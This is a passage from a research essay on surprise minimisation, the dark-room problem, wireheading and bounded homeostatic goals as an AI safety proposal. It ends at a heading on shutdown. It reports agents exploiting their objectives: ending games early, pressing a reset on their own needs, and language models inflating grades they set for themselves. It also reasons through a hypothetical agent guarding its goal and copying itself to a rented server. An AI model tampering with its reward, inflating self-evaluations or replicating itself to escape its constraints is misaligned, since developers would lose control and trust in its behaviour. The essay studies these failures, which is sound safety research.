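Ngo also thinks active inference lacks an account of conflict between goals. He illustrates the problem with Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and who merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Unless the weights are equal, one of them gets all the cake. If they are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets it. Tossing a coin would be fairer, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its outcomes. (If each extra slice were worth less than the one before, the weighted average would favour sharing the cake, so the example depends on its simple utilities.)

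The planner prefers the toss if C = (0.5, 0.5) over "Alice gets the cake" and "Bob gets the cake", because the toss then scores zero and giving the cake to either person for certain scores 0.69. But C does not represent Alice and Bob as parties with interests of their own. Each has a reason to exaggerate before the toss to shift C, and the loser has a reason to back out afterwards. The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them with more weight on the more confident ones, which also rewards exaggeration. Ngo suggests treating an agent as a coalition whose members bet on predictions, bid for control of plans and vote on values. He calls the proposal vague and tentative, and says he is confused about how minimising expected free energy works.

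## Surprise-minimising agents in quiet and unstable worlds

The active inference planner takes its goals from a distribution that a designer usually writes. Without that distribution, an agent that only minimises surprise seems able to succeed by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. Philosophers and psychologists call this the *dark-room problem*, and they disagree about whether the free energy principle resolves it. Computer scientists have built surprise-minimising agents with no preferences written in, and these agents play some games almost perfectly but stand still in others.

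### The dark room

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between Thornton as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Clark as a philosopher. Thornton sees a dilemma for the theory that agents minimise surprise. If surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, agents should shut out their senses or move to the dullest place they can find. If it depends on how agents interpret the world, and a theorist may give them any interpretation, the theory becomes true by definition.

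Friston replies that surprise is relative to a model, and that a dark room is improbable under most animals' models. Suppose an animal's model gives "lit and fed" a probability of 0.5 and "dark and hungry" 0.01. The first has a surprise of 0.69 nats and the second 4.6. An animal that stays in the dark has perfectly regular sensations, with zero entropy, but its surprise is 4.6 nats at every moment, so it should leave. Friston adds that the dark is unsurprising to species that evolved to live in caves.

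This reply works only if time in the dark cannot overturn the animal's expectations of food and light, which Friston attributes to evolution and development. Suppose instead that the animal learns by counting, and its model consists of 100 past observations, including 50 of "lit and fed" and one of "dark and hungry". After 100 more observations, all "dark and hungry", that state has a surprise of 0.68 nats and "lit and fed" has risen to 1.39, so the animal now has a reason to stay in the dark.

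Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, object that such an expectation functions as a desire. Following Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, they point out that someone lying in the dark can accurately predict that they will get hungrier and then die. An agent that expects to drink but isn't drinking can remove the mismatch by finding water or by revising the expectation, and revising it may be easier. If the expectation cannot be revised, it is hard to explain why some people fast or go on hunger strike. And if theorists can add whatever expectation fits the behaviour, they can explain anything, for example by saying that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because it is "self-reinforcing", which Noam Chomsky criticised as empty.

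Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that brains make optimistic predictions and hold them with different degrees of confidence, or *precision*. A confident prediction of being fed leads to eating. A hunger striker doesn't eat because a social expectation has temporarily gained more precision than the bodily one. They accept that goals and predictions do not differ in kind, and see this as an advantage because the same learning process can then explain where goals come from. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, also see the idea that some predictions take priority over others as a compelling starting point.

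In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone reply that what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. They add that people often try to defeat their own predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction would make them drink more. A defender could say that this pessimistic prediction has low precision. But the person may be very confident of it, so "precision" would measure how much they want the outcome rather than how sure they are of it.

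Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give a different answer in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that an agent minimising surprise over the long run has to be curious now, because what it learns outside the dark room helps it avoid surprise later. Their argument relies on the information term in expected free energy, although three of the four (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley) had already argued that this term does not follow from variational free energy. Curiosity also gives an agent a reason to leave the room only while it has something to learn. That does not seem to explain Sun and Firestone's examples of people who replay a favourite song, or a terminally ill patient who finally takes a longed-for trip.

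Sun and Firestone seem right that the animal leaves the room because it expects food. Minimising surprise only turns that expectation into action. This need not be a problem for an engineer who is willing to write the expectations by hand, but it leaves open what surprise minimisation can achieve without them.

### An agent with no preferences built in

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested this with an agent that learns which states to expect entirely from its own recent past. (The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning".) Its reward for reaching a state s is

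r(s) = ln p(s)

where p is a probability distribution, or *density*, fitted to the states the agent has visited so far in the current episode. The reward is therefore minus the surprise. At each step the agent chooses an action, arrives in a new state, receives the logarithm of that state's probability, adds the state to its record and refits the density. The record starts afresh with each episode. The densities are mostly simple. For Tetris, the density is just the fraction of the time that each square of the board has contained a block.

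The agent's policy takes the fitted density and the time step as inputs, along with the current state. An example based on the paper's cartoon of a robot in bad weather shows why. Suppose the robot has spent ten days outside, each with a different kind of weather, and all ten kinds remain equally likely. The robot estimates probabilities by counting, and starts each count at one so that no outcome has zero probability. Entering a shelter for the first time has a surprise of 3.0 nats, compared with about 2.4 for another day outside. But the surprise of the shelter falls to 2.4 on the second day, 2.0 on the third and 1.8 on the fourth, while that of the weather stays at about 2.4. By the fourth day, the robot has accumulated less surprise in the shelter than it would have outside. A policy given only the robot's location could not distinguish a first day in the shelter from a fourth, although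 the rewards differ, and would struggle to learn that going in reduces surprise later.

When the state includes the density, the reward is a fixed function of that state, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can maximise it. SMiRL is therefore still formally a reward maximiser. The experiment tests whether designers can do without a reward written for the task.

SMiRL also makes a state more attractive the more often the agent visits it, whereas a fixed distribution C discourages the agent from spending more than a set share of its time in any state. Under SMiRL, an agent that stays in one state forever gets a perfect score, whichever state it is.

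### Tetris, Doom and falling robots

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered if the agent does nothing useful. In their version of Tetris, pieces made of three squares fall onto a board four squares wide and ten high. After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained directly on the penalty for losing. Cleared boards look similar, so clearing rows keeps the board predictable. Two novelty-seeking agents got worse with training because they built more varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows.

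In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while boxes hit it. On a treadmill it learned to jump forward, but it walked well only with an added bonus for novelty. SMiRL also needed this bonus in a haunted house, where the agent had to find doors that moved between episodes and led to a room its pursuers could not enter. With the bonus, the agent accepted more surprise early on in return for much less later. An agent that seeks stability may therefore have to explore new states before it can find stable ones.

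According to the paper's appendix, the agent initially avoided surprise by ending its games early. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces in a single tower, which ended the game before the board could vary much. In Doom, it ended each episode as soon as possible and so returned to a similar starting state. Berseth and colleagues therefore made the Doom agent invulnerable during training, and let Tetris continue on an empty board after each loss. Ending early also helps the Tetris agent because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra move can never raise the total. An early death could suit the hungry animal for a similar reason. The changes to the games build in the designers' judgement that dying is not an acceptable way to avoid surprise, although they are not a task reward.

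### Quiet worlds

Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable a game is by comparing the entropy of the states that trained agents visit with the entropy under random play. In an unstable game, random play produces about as much entropy as novelty seeking, and only surprise minimisation changes it much. In a stable game, novelty seeking changes the entropy more than surprise minimisation does. The table gives four of their nine results. The games have different state variables, so the figures are best compared within a row.

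| Game | Surprise minimiser, relative to random play | Novelty seeker, relative to random play | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −43.1 | −0.3 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 | −10.4 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | −26.5 | 30.8 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | −2.9 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

A negative sum indicates an unstable game. The researchers expected SMiRL to do well in such games and poorly in most Atari games, where the sum is usually near zero or positive. However, the sum does not measure whether low entropy is useful. In Gravitar, for example, the surprise minimiser lowered entropy considerably, but this is not evidence that it played well.

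*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) tested a surprise minimiser in a maze where nothing moved except the agent. It stood still, while an agent with the opposite reward, −ln p(s), explored and found the goal. In a second game, butterflies flew about at random. The surprise minimiser caught them, because the map stops changing once they are gone, while the surprise maximiser avoided them.

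They then built an agent that chooses between rewards for minimising and maximising surprise at the start of each episode. It favours the reward that changes entropy by the larger percentage relative to random play. If random play has an entropy of 10 nats, and minimising surprise lowers it to 9 while maximising surprise raises it to 15, the changes are 10% and 50%, so the agent mostly maximises. The agent chose to maximise surprise in the maze and to minimise it in Tetris and on a large map of butterflies. On that map it caught more than half of the butterflies, although it received no points for catching them.

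The rule is less reliable than these results suggest. When Hugessen and colleagues filled the large map with many more butterflies, random play caught a lot of them by accident. Entropy was therefore already low, and the agent could change it more by raising it, so it learned to avoid butterflies even though the designers still wanted it to catch them. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as random play, so entropy could not distinguish good play from bad.

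*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) combines the two objectives by setting two policies against each other. One controls the agent for a fixed number of steps and is trained to leave it somewhere surprising. The other then takes over and is trained to minimise surprise. The surprise minimiser cannot settle in a dark room because its opponent keeps moving it. But Hugessen and colleagues note that this kind of training can be unstable.

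### Balancing a pole without a reward

*Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (Hill, 2025) applies a related idea to a standard control problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The controller is a network of 30 cells on a grid, and it never receives the task's score. Each cell has an expected level of activity, and it adjusts both this expectation and its connections according to the difference between its expected and actual activity. Cells for which this difference stays large move to another square on the grid.

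Hill tested a punishment, a burst of random signals, modelled on an experiment in which living neurons in a dish played the game Pong. He compared punishing the network when the pole fell, punishing it when the pole fell or tilted, and not punishing it. All three versions gave very similar results. The network often kept the pole up for the full 500 steps within its first ten attempts. Hill concludes that minimising prediction error was sufficient, because a balanced pole produces steady, predictable input.

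This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Hill acknowledges that random bursts carry little information about what the network did wrong, so it is unsurprising that removing them changed little. Success was also short-lived, and a network that lasted 500 steps might fail after ten on its next attempt. To get a stable controller, Hill froze each network the first time it reached 500 steps. He tested 100 frozen networks 100 times each, and they succeeded 82% of the time on average. But this method uses the task's own measure of success to choose which controller to keep. Hill does not compare it with changing networks at random until one succeeds, so it is hard to say how much minimising error contributed.

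The task is also unusually favourable. The simulation stops when the pole tilts by about 12 degrees, and the next attempt starts with the pole near upright. A real pole that falls over lies still on the floor, which is its most predictable state. The simulation never reaches that state, so the steadiest input available to the network comes from the behaviour the designer wants.

### The opposite objective also keeps the pole up

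Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to do as many different things as possible for as long as possible. They call this the *maximum occupancy principle*. At each step, the agent earns

α · (entropy of its actions) + β · (entropy of the next state, given its action)

with later steps discounted. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts. Death removes all variety, so the agent avoids it without any reward for staying alive. In their version of the pole problem, there are five possible actions. If the agent chooses among them evenly, it earns ln 5, or 1.61 nats, per step from its actions. After a fall it has only one action left and earns nothing.

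This agent also kept the pole from falling, but constantly swung it from side to side, a behaviour the researchers call dancing. An agent that received 1 point per step for staying up held the pole close to vertical. Three very different objectives (predictable input, varied behaviour and points for survival) all keep a pole up when a fall ends the episode, so success at this task is weak evidence for any one of them.

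Agents that seek variety face a problem similar to the dark-room problem, in which a surprise minimiser gets stuck where nothing changes. A novelty seeker can get stuck in front of a television showing random noise, because it can never predict the next image. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this kind of behaviour with a room where an agent's movements had random results. An agent that valued varied states was drawn to the room, but less so if it planned far enough ahead to take running out of food into account.

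### When avoiding surprise is enough

Pure surprise avoidance gives useful behaviour when the most predictable condition an agent can find and maintain is one its designer wants. Predictability depends on which variables the designer includes in the density. An unstable world helps because doing nothing no longer keeps things predictable, but it isn't sufficient, since the agent in Tetris, which is unstable, still found it could stack a tower and lose.

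Berseth and colleagues argue that surprise minimisation can work in the real world because weather, accidents and other agents constantly disturb any order. This is plausible, and a robot that learned to build itself a shelter would have learned something difficult. But it would then have no reason to leave the shelter, just as a surprise-minimising agent has no reason to leave a dark room.

Designers can add preferences back when the condition fails. Berseth and colleagues did this in Tetris by adding example boards to the agent's record before it started, and the agent then built similar box and checkerboard patterns. The density then acts as a preferred distribution, much like the planner's C. Berseth and colleagues also added SMiRL's reward to ordinary task rewards, which sped up learning to walk and reduced falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive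 Control* (2021) found that adding SMiRL's reward made energy use steadier in a simulation of office energy pricing.

Berseth and colleagues suggest that the added reward might also discourage an agent from exploiting a badly written task reward, by penalising unusual behaviour, though they did not test this. But the density follows the agent's own behaviour, so an exploit would stop being unusual once the agent had repeated it often enough.

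A can-collecting robot trained only to minimise surprise would do best to park in a closed cupboard. Letting its battery run flat might be even better if it could still record readings, because they would never change again. It would collect cans only if loose cans made its surroundings less predictable and it had no quieter place to go.

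## An agent that can reset its own needs

A robot that avoids surprise by parking in a cupboard still has to find the cupboard. If an agent's score depends only on its internal condition, it could skip that step and change the condition directly. People do something similar. Someone who thinks of themselves as successful can apply to a demanding university, which may confirm the belief or damage it. They can also protect the belief by deciding that the university's courses never interested them much and applying somewhere easier, which avoids the harder test.

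*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) models such choices as a trade-off between how useful a belief is and the cost of adopting it, measured by the new belief's divergence from the old one. Suppose the applicant is 80% sure of being talented and 50% sure of wanting to take the courses. After a rejection, dropping to 50% on talent gives a divergence of 0.22 nats, while dropping to 40% on the courses gives only 0.02. Losing interest is the smaller change, and it preserves the flattering belief.

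*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (Fisher and Hohwy, 2024) argues that reality limits wishful thinking. A person who expects to be holding a cup of coffee will keep registering an error if there is no coffee. But the paper also predicts that biases will last, because agents look for observations that confirm what they already believe. Reality can correct a belief only if the agent does something that tests it.

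### What an ideal agent would do

The classic case of wireheading is a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reports that the rats even forgot to eat and sleep. The paper distinguishes two ways for an artificial agent to tamper with its reward. It can change the function that computes the reward or the information that function receives.

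Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what ideal agents would do with a "delusion box" that replaces their observations with any they choose. A reward seeker would set its reward to the maximum. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and it averages 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it is two-thirds sure the box exists. A prediction seeker, which closely resembles a surprise minimiser, would feed itself a sequence it can predict perfectly. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because the box teaches it nothing about the world.

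Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reward seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because the delusion box gives it full reward as long as it survives. A reward maximiser that can wirehead would therefore end up pursuing a stability objective that nobody chose for it.

### Three needs and a reset

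The delusion box can give the maximum reward at every step, forever. Chase Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) tests a reward with a fixed limit. The agents play two small grid games. In DoorKey, they have to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, they have to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving a game earns 1 point minus a time deduction, which is about 0.02 for a typical shortest solution in DoorKey.

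Each agent also has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view slightly reduces the need to explore, picking up the key removes the need to grasp, and opening the door removes the need to open. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 0.75. The agent's reward, here called satiation, is the drop in drive, as with the hungry animal.

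In some runs, Metoyer turned an action that otherwise does nothing into a reset that sets all three needs to zero. This is the second kind of tampering that Everitt and colleagues describe, since it changes the reward function's input and not the function itself. Using the reset at the start gives a reward of 0.75. Using it again mostly recovers reward lost since the last reset. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, the drive reaches 0.03 after 16 steps, and a second reset gives a reward of 0.03, which offsets the 0.03 the agent lost while the needs grew.

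The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 2 million steps per run. A run counts as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in the last tenth of training. PPO learns from estimates of how much better each action turned out than expected. In the table, "rescaled" means PPO put these estimates on a common scale within each small batch.

| Game | Growth of needs per step | Estimates | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
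|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | rescaled | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | not rescaled | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | rescaled | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | not rescaled | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | rescaled | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the reset cut the number of solved runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. The number also fell in KeyCorridor, to below the 6 of 20 that Metoyer had predicted.

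### Solving would have paid more

These failures are surprising because the agents had little to gain from the reset. The drops in drive can never add up to more than the drive at the start, so an agent that fails the task earns at most 0.75 in total, however often it presses the reset. After the experiments, Metoyer found the shortest solution to 200 layouts of each game and calculated what each solution would have earned. With the reset available, the best route was to press it once or twice and then solve the game, which earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained DoorKey agents typically earned about 0.7 on the same layouts.

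This check assumes that the agent can see the whole grid, but the actual agents saw only a seven-by-seven window. The limited view doesn't explain their behaviour, because agents without the reset had the same view and learned to solve DoorKey in about 20 steps at the slower growth rate. The agents with the reset could have done the same by ignoring it.

The delusion box is the best available choice for Ring and Orseau's reward seeker. The agent here would do best by solving the game, but its learning algorithm fails to find that strategy. Everitt and colleagues look for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper, which would remove the incentive to use the delusion box. But in Metoyer's calculation on a smaller grid, the reset added at most 0.05 to the best possible return, and making it available was still enough to ruin learning.

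### Satisfied at random

The agents' choices stayed close to random, so they did not behave much like the rats. The median entropy of their choices was between 1.84 and 1.94 nats in the four DoorKey settings, where choosing evenly among the seven actions gives 1.95. At the slower growth rate they pressed the reset on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected by chance. At the faster rate they pressed it on 19% to 27%. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task rather than that it learned to tamper.

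Metoyer's untested explanation is that a random agent already keeps its drive low. By a rough calculation, an agent that pressed about every seventh step at the slower growth rate would keep its drive near 0.01 and collect about 0.69 of the possible 0.75. Each press also brings an immediate reward, while a random agent rarely reaches the goal, so the frequent small rewards may keep the agent from learning from the rare large one. The logs are consistent with this explanation. Half of the DoorKey runs had reached the goal by about step 27,000, but of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had shown signs of learning how to reach it.

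The reset also removes useful hints. Picking up the key earns a reward of 0.25 when the need to grasp is at 0.5, but only about 0.002 seven steps after a reset. This could explain why satiation stopped helping, but not why agents with a reset did worse than agents with no satiation reward.

They did much worse. With rescaling, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs and KeyCorridor in all 20, against 1 and 0 for agents with a resettable signal. (Without rescaling, the task reward alone never solved DoorKey, so there was nothing for the reset to spoil.)

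Satiation without the reset raised the DoorKey figure from 11 to 20, but this is weak support for stability objectives. Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast, although Metoyer had predicted that growing needs would speed up learning. The benefit therefore seems to come from the one-off rewards that the designer chose to give for the key and the door. When exploring was the only need, a plain novelty bonus worked better.

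### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer also charged the agent for each press, in DoorKey with the slower growth rate and rescaling.

| Cost per press | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved runs (of 20) | 1 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of steps spent pressing | 6.1% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough and that only 3 runs would succeed. In hindsight, the result makes sense, because an agent choosing at random presses about 91 times in 640 steps and so loses about 9.1 points, far more than it can gain from satiation. But the remedy works only if the designer can identify tampering and penalise it, which is easy with one labelled action and much harder with a robot that could interfere with its sensors in many ways.

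Of the 23 hypotheses that Metoyer wrote down before testing, 9 failed. Several of them concerned *farming*, in which an agent without a reset repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to relieve its need to grasp. In DoorKey with rescaling, no agents farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Farming was a poor strategy because the agents' other needs went unmet. At a growth rate of 1/20, agents that farmed ended up with a satiation reward of about −1.4 per episode. Metoyer expected farming in KeyCorridor too, but agents tried it early in training and then gave it up. Removing the reset therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will meet its needs as the designer intended.

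### Other learners and larger systems

These results come from one algorithm, PPO, in two small games where the reset was always within reach. Metoyer did not vary PPO's bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which could matter a lot since the failed policies are nearly random. A different algorithm, or PPO with different settings, might find the solution. A programming error also kept door openings from affecting the reward during each game's first training episode, and Metoyer can't say how much difference this made.

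Metoyer speculates that a signal an AI system can fill itself might also drown out a rare task reward when developers train language models, but did not test this. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) examines models that grade their own work. Metoyer reports that these models inflated their grades when the grades set the reward. This behaviour is closer to the delusion box, because a model rewarded for high grades does earn more by inflating them. The result is not evidence that a large model would make the mistake PPO made here.

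### A blanket does not prevent wireheading

The reset lets an agent lower its needs without changing anything outside itself. Suppose an agent holds a key half the time, and its need to grasp is low exactly when it does. The need then carries 0.69 nats of information about whether the agent holds the key. If the agent also resets the need half the time, whether or not it has the key, this falls to 0.22 nats. If it always resets the need, the need stays low with or without the key, and the information falls to zero.

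A Markov blanket does not prevent an agent from resetting its own needs. Friston's scheme rules out direct influence between internal and external states, but it allows active states to affect internal ones, as they do in a reset. The reset would not increase Critch's infiltration or exfiltration either, because nothing crosses the boundary except by the permitted routes. If an agent constantly reset its needs, they would no longer depend on the outside world at all, so they would be perfectly screened from it. Placing the needs outside the blanket, as Solms and colleagues do with the body, only turns the reset into an ordinary action on the environment. Sutton and Barto's rule that an agent must not be able to change its reward at will excludes the reset, but it restricts what the agent can do and does not concern conditional independence.

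Drugs may give animals a similar shortcut. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) extends the theory of the hungry animal by assuming that cocaine directly raises a regulated variable, probably the background level of dopamine in part of the brain, so each dose registers as the relief of a need. Repeated use also slowly raises the set point. In the model, this is why rats with six hours of access a day take more and more cocaine, while rats with one hour do not, because their set point has time to recover between sessions. A drifting set point would also undermine the limit on reward in Metoyer's experiment. If the target rises and the agent doesn't count this as a loss, its total relief can exceed the drive it started with.

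*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes defining an agent's goals in terms of its learned model of the environment. The need to grasp would then depend on whether the agent has the key according to its model, and pressing the reset would not change that. But such a goal concerns the key rather than the agent's own condition, so it is no longer strictly a stability objective. It also works only while the model stays accurate, and an agent may change its model to protect a belief, as the university applicant did.

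## Bounded needs as a proposal for safer AI

Agents with bounded needs failed in Metoyer's games when they could reset those needs. Some researchers still think that bounded needs would make AI safer than an open-ended reward. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued for this since 2017. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he proposes giving an AI system several needs, each with a target range, and penalising it for too much as well as too little. He wants to avoid dangers like the paperclip machine, for which one more paperclip is always an improvement.

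### Why a surplus cannot pay for a shortage

Suppose the can-collecting robot should gather 10 cans and build up a reserve of 10 units of charge. It starts with neither, and each hour it can add either one can or one unit of charge. One designer gives it 1.1 points for each can and 1 point for each unit of charge. Another designer penalises it by the sum of the squared distances from the two targets.

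| Hours available | Result | Linear sum (higher is better) | Squared deviations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 cans, 0 charge | 22 | 200 |
| 20 | 10 cans, 10 charge | 21 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 cans, 0 charge | 13.2 | 104 |
| 12 | 10 cans, 2 charge | 13 | 64 |
| 12 | 6 cans, 6 charge | 12.6 | 32 |

With the linear sum, a can is worth slightly more than a unit of charge, so the robot never builds up any charge. Squaring the deviations penalises extra cans. If the robot uses the first 20 hours well, the penalty reaches 0, and it then has no reason to do anything, because one more can would raise the penalty to 1.

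The penalty for excess stops a surplus of cans from making up for a lack of charge. Squaring the distances spreads a shortage evenly. If the designer added up the unsquared distances, the last two rows would tie at 8.

Pihlakas claims several benefits for safety. An agent has only so much to gain from any one need, so the stakes are lower. Extreme effort on one need pulls the others out of range. Tasks end, since an agent that has made about 100 paperclips can rest instead of looking for tiny improvements. He also expects such agents to accept interruption and changes to their goals more easily. For goals without a natural ceiling, such as savings, he proposes diminishing returns, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

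The claim about stakes is only half right, because bounded needs limit the agent's possible gain but not its possible loss. One need that is 20 units out of range adds 400 to the loss, more than the 360 added by ten needs that are each 6 units out. Anyone able to push one need far from its target could therefore make the agent neglect all the others, a risk that Pihlakas acknowledges. A badly chosen target causes similar trouble, because the robot never rests if it can't reach the target.

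### Can current systems keep needs in range?

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) introduced benchmarks for these ideas in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The eight main environments cover bounded needs, diminishing returns, sustainable use of resources and sharing. They are meant to expose agents that overfill a bounded need, sacrifice one goal for another, ignore safety constraints or use up resources that others depend on. Pihlakas reports that standard reinforcement learning algorithms are a poor fit for these tasks, and that training agents to imitate good behaviour has not been enough to solve them. So far the benchmarks mainly show that bounded needs are hard to learn, and they have not shown that an agent which learns them is safer.

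In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave similar problems as text to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model received the current levels and its last rewards and replied with one or two whole numbers. Each task had 10 trials of 100 steps, and the model had access to the full history.

| Task | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more are left | Claude took too much; GPT let the stock fill up and then harvested too little |
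| Keep one internal level near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models sometimes drove one level far above its target |
| Divide 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns | Both models tended to put everything into one goal |

In one trial of the last task, Claude divided its units fairly evenly for several steps and then gave all 10 to the first goal until the end, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint that balance was beneficial helped, but GPT still finished one trial with totals of 125 and 1,105.

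These results do not give a failure rate, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose deliberately print selected failures without totals, though they have released the raw logs. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that some trials went well to the end, and that models that went wrong usually did not recover.

In the worst printed trial, GPT had to keep two levels, A and B, near 100. At the end, A was 3 above its target and B was 10,978 above. From step 31, GPT kept raising its dose of B from 15 units to 325, usually by 5 at a time.

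Such failures are less like runaway optimisers than they look, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose make that comparison. The reward fell as B moved further from its target, so GPT was not maximising the reward. It wasn't maximising B either, because it took none whenever it fed A, though it could have taken any amount at every step. From step 8 on, wherever the printed log includes GPT's latest observation, GPT fed A if A was below target and fed B otherwise. This looks like a simple rule with no option for doing nothing, combined with a habit of counting upwards.

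That reading fits two of the explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer. They note that the models seemed unable to wait when they had two needs, although they could wait when they had one. They also suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its recent answers instead of following its instructions. According to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), an earlier study of simulated stock trading also found that pattern-matching was the main reason agents drifted from their goals. Other suggestions in *BioBlue* are that models fall back on maximisation when uncertain, that developers train them on linear sums of several scores, and that long repetition disturbs their internal state. The experiment can't show which of these explanations are correct.

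The failures often began after dozens of good steps, when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) still had plenty of room. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes similar failures in Vending-Bench, where models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs in which it got stuck in loops and rarely recovered, with no clear link to a full context window. Long tasks can evidently make models fail in ways that have little to do with bounded needs.

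*BioBlue* tested two small models from 2024, so its results may not hold for current ones. It still shows that describing a bounded need to a model does not guarantee bounded behaviour. Nobody had trained these models on bounded needs, so the experiment did not test Pihlakas's proposal.

### Do trained systems aim at their reward?

Training an agent on bounded needs might not make it aim to keep those needs in range. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scored well, and a system can score well while aiming at something else, such as the grade itself. A model that aimed to please its grader would keep a need in range only to the extent that the grader could detect a failure. Replacing an open-ended score with a bounded one would change what the grader rewards, but the model might still aim at the grade.

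### A bounded goal can still justify extreme measures

Critics point out that even an agent successfully trained to want exactly 10 cans in its bin still maximises its expected closeness to that target. Once it has the cans, it can keep improving its odds of meeting the target by recounting them or guarding the bin.

A small penalty for each action sometimes solves this. If the robot assigns a 1% probability to having miscounted by one can, its expected penalty for miscounting is 0.01. If each recount halves that probability and adds an action penalty of 0.001, the robot will recount three times and stop, because a fourth recount would reduce the expected penalty for miscounting by only about 0.0006.

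When the risk is larger, even a modest goal can be worth defending strongly, because the expected penalties add up over a long future. Losing all 10 cans carries a penalty of 100, so a 1% chance each day that someone empties the bin gives an expected penalty of 1 a day. If the robot replaces the cans after each theft and the daily discount factor is 0.99, the discounted total is about 100. The robot would therefore accept an empty charge reserve for a whole day to build a barrier that ended the thefts.

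One of Pihlakas's two replies is that someone who asks for 100 paperclips usually wants to take them away and use them, so the agent shouldn't try to keep the count at 100. This is sensible, and it suggests that designers should ask for a finished task instead of a level to maintain where they can. But it gives up part of the analogy with organisms, whose needs never end.

His other reply is that building walls is a goal with diminishing returns, so at some point the agent should turn to other things. He applies this even to safety. An AI with an unlimited desire to confirm that it was safe might spend all its resources on checking. Diminishing returns limit such efforts if the agent's other needs compete for the same resources, but a very capable agent might be able to meet all those needs and build the wall as well.

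An agent that finds every action slightly unpleasant, and so prefers not to overdo things, could also delegate. It could rent a server, copy itself without the part that makes action unpleasant, and let the copy guard the paperclips tirelessly. This would take little effort and bring a small gain. Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, but answers that homeostasis is one of several necessary properties and was never meant to be sufficient. He also disputes that the copy would have no downside for the original agent, which would be accountable for what the copy did and should count any harm to its own needs.

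That answer works only for harms that affect the agent's listed needs. If the copy damages anything else, the penalty is zero. So the designer still has to list everything that matters, which is one of the main difficulties with writing a reward.

### Shutdown and changes of target

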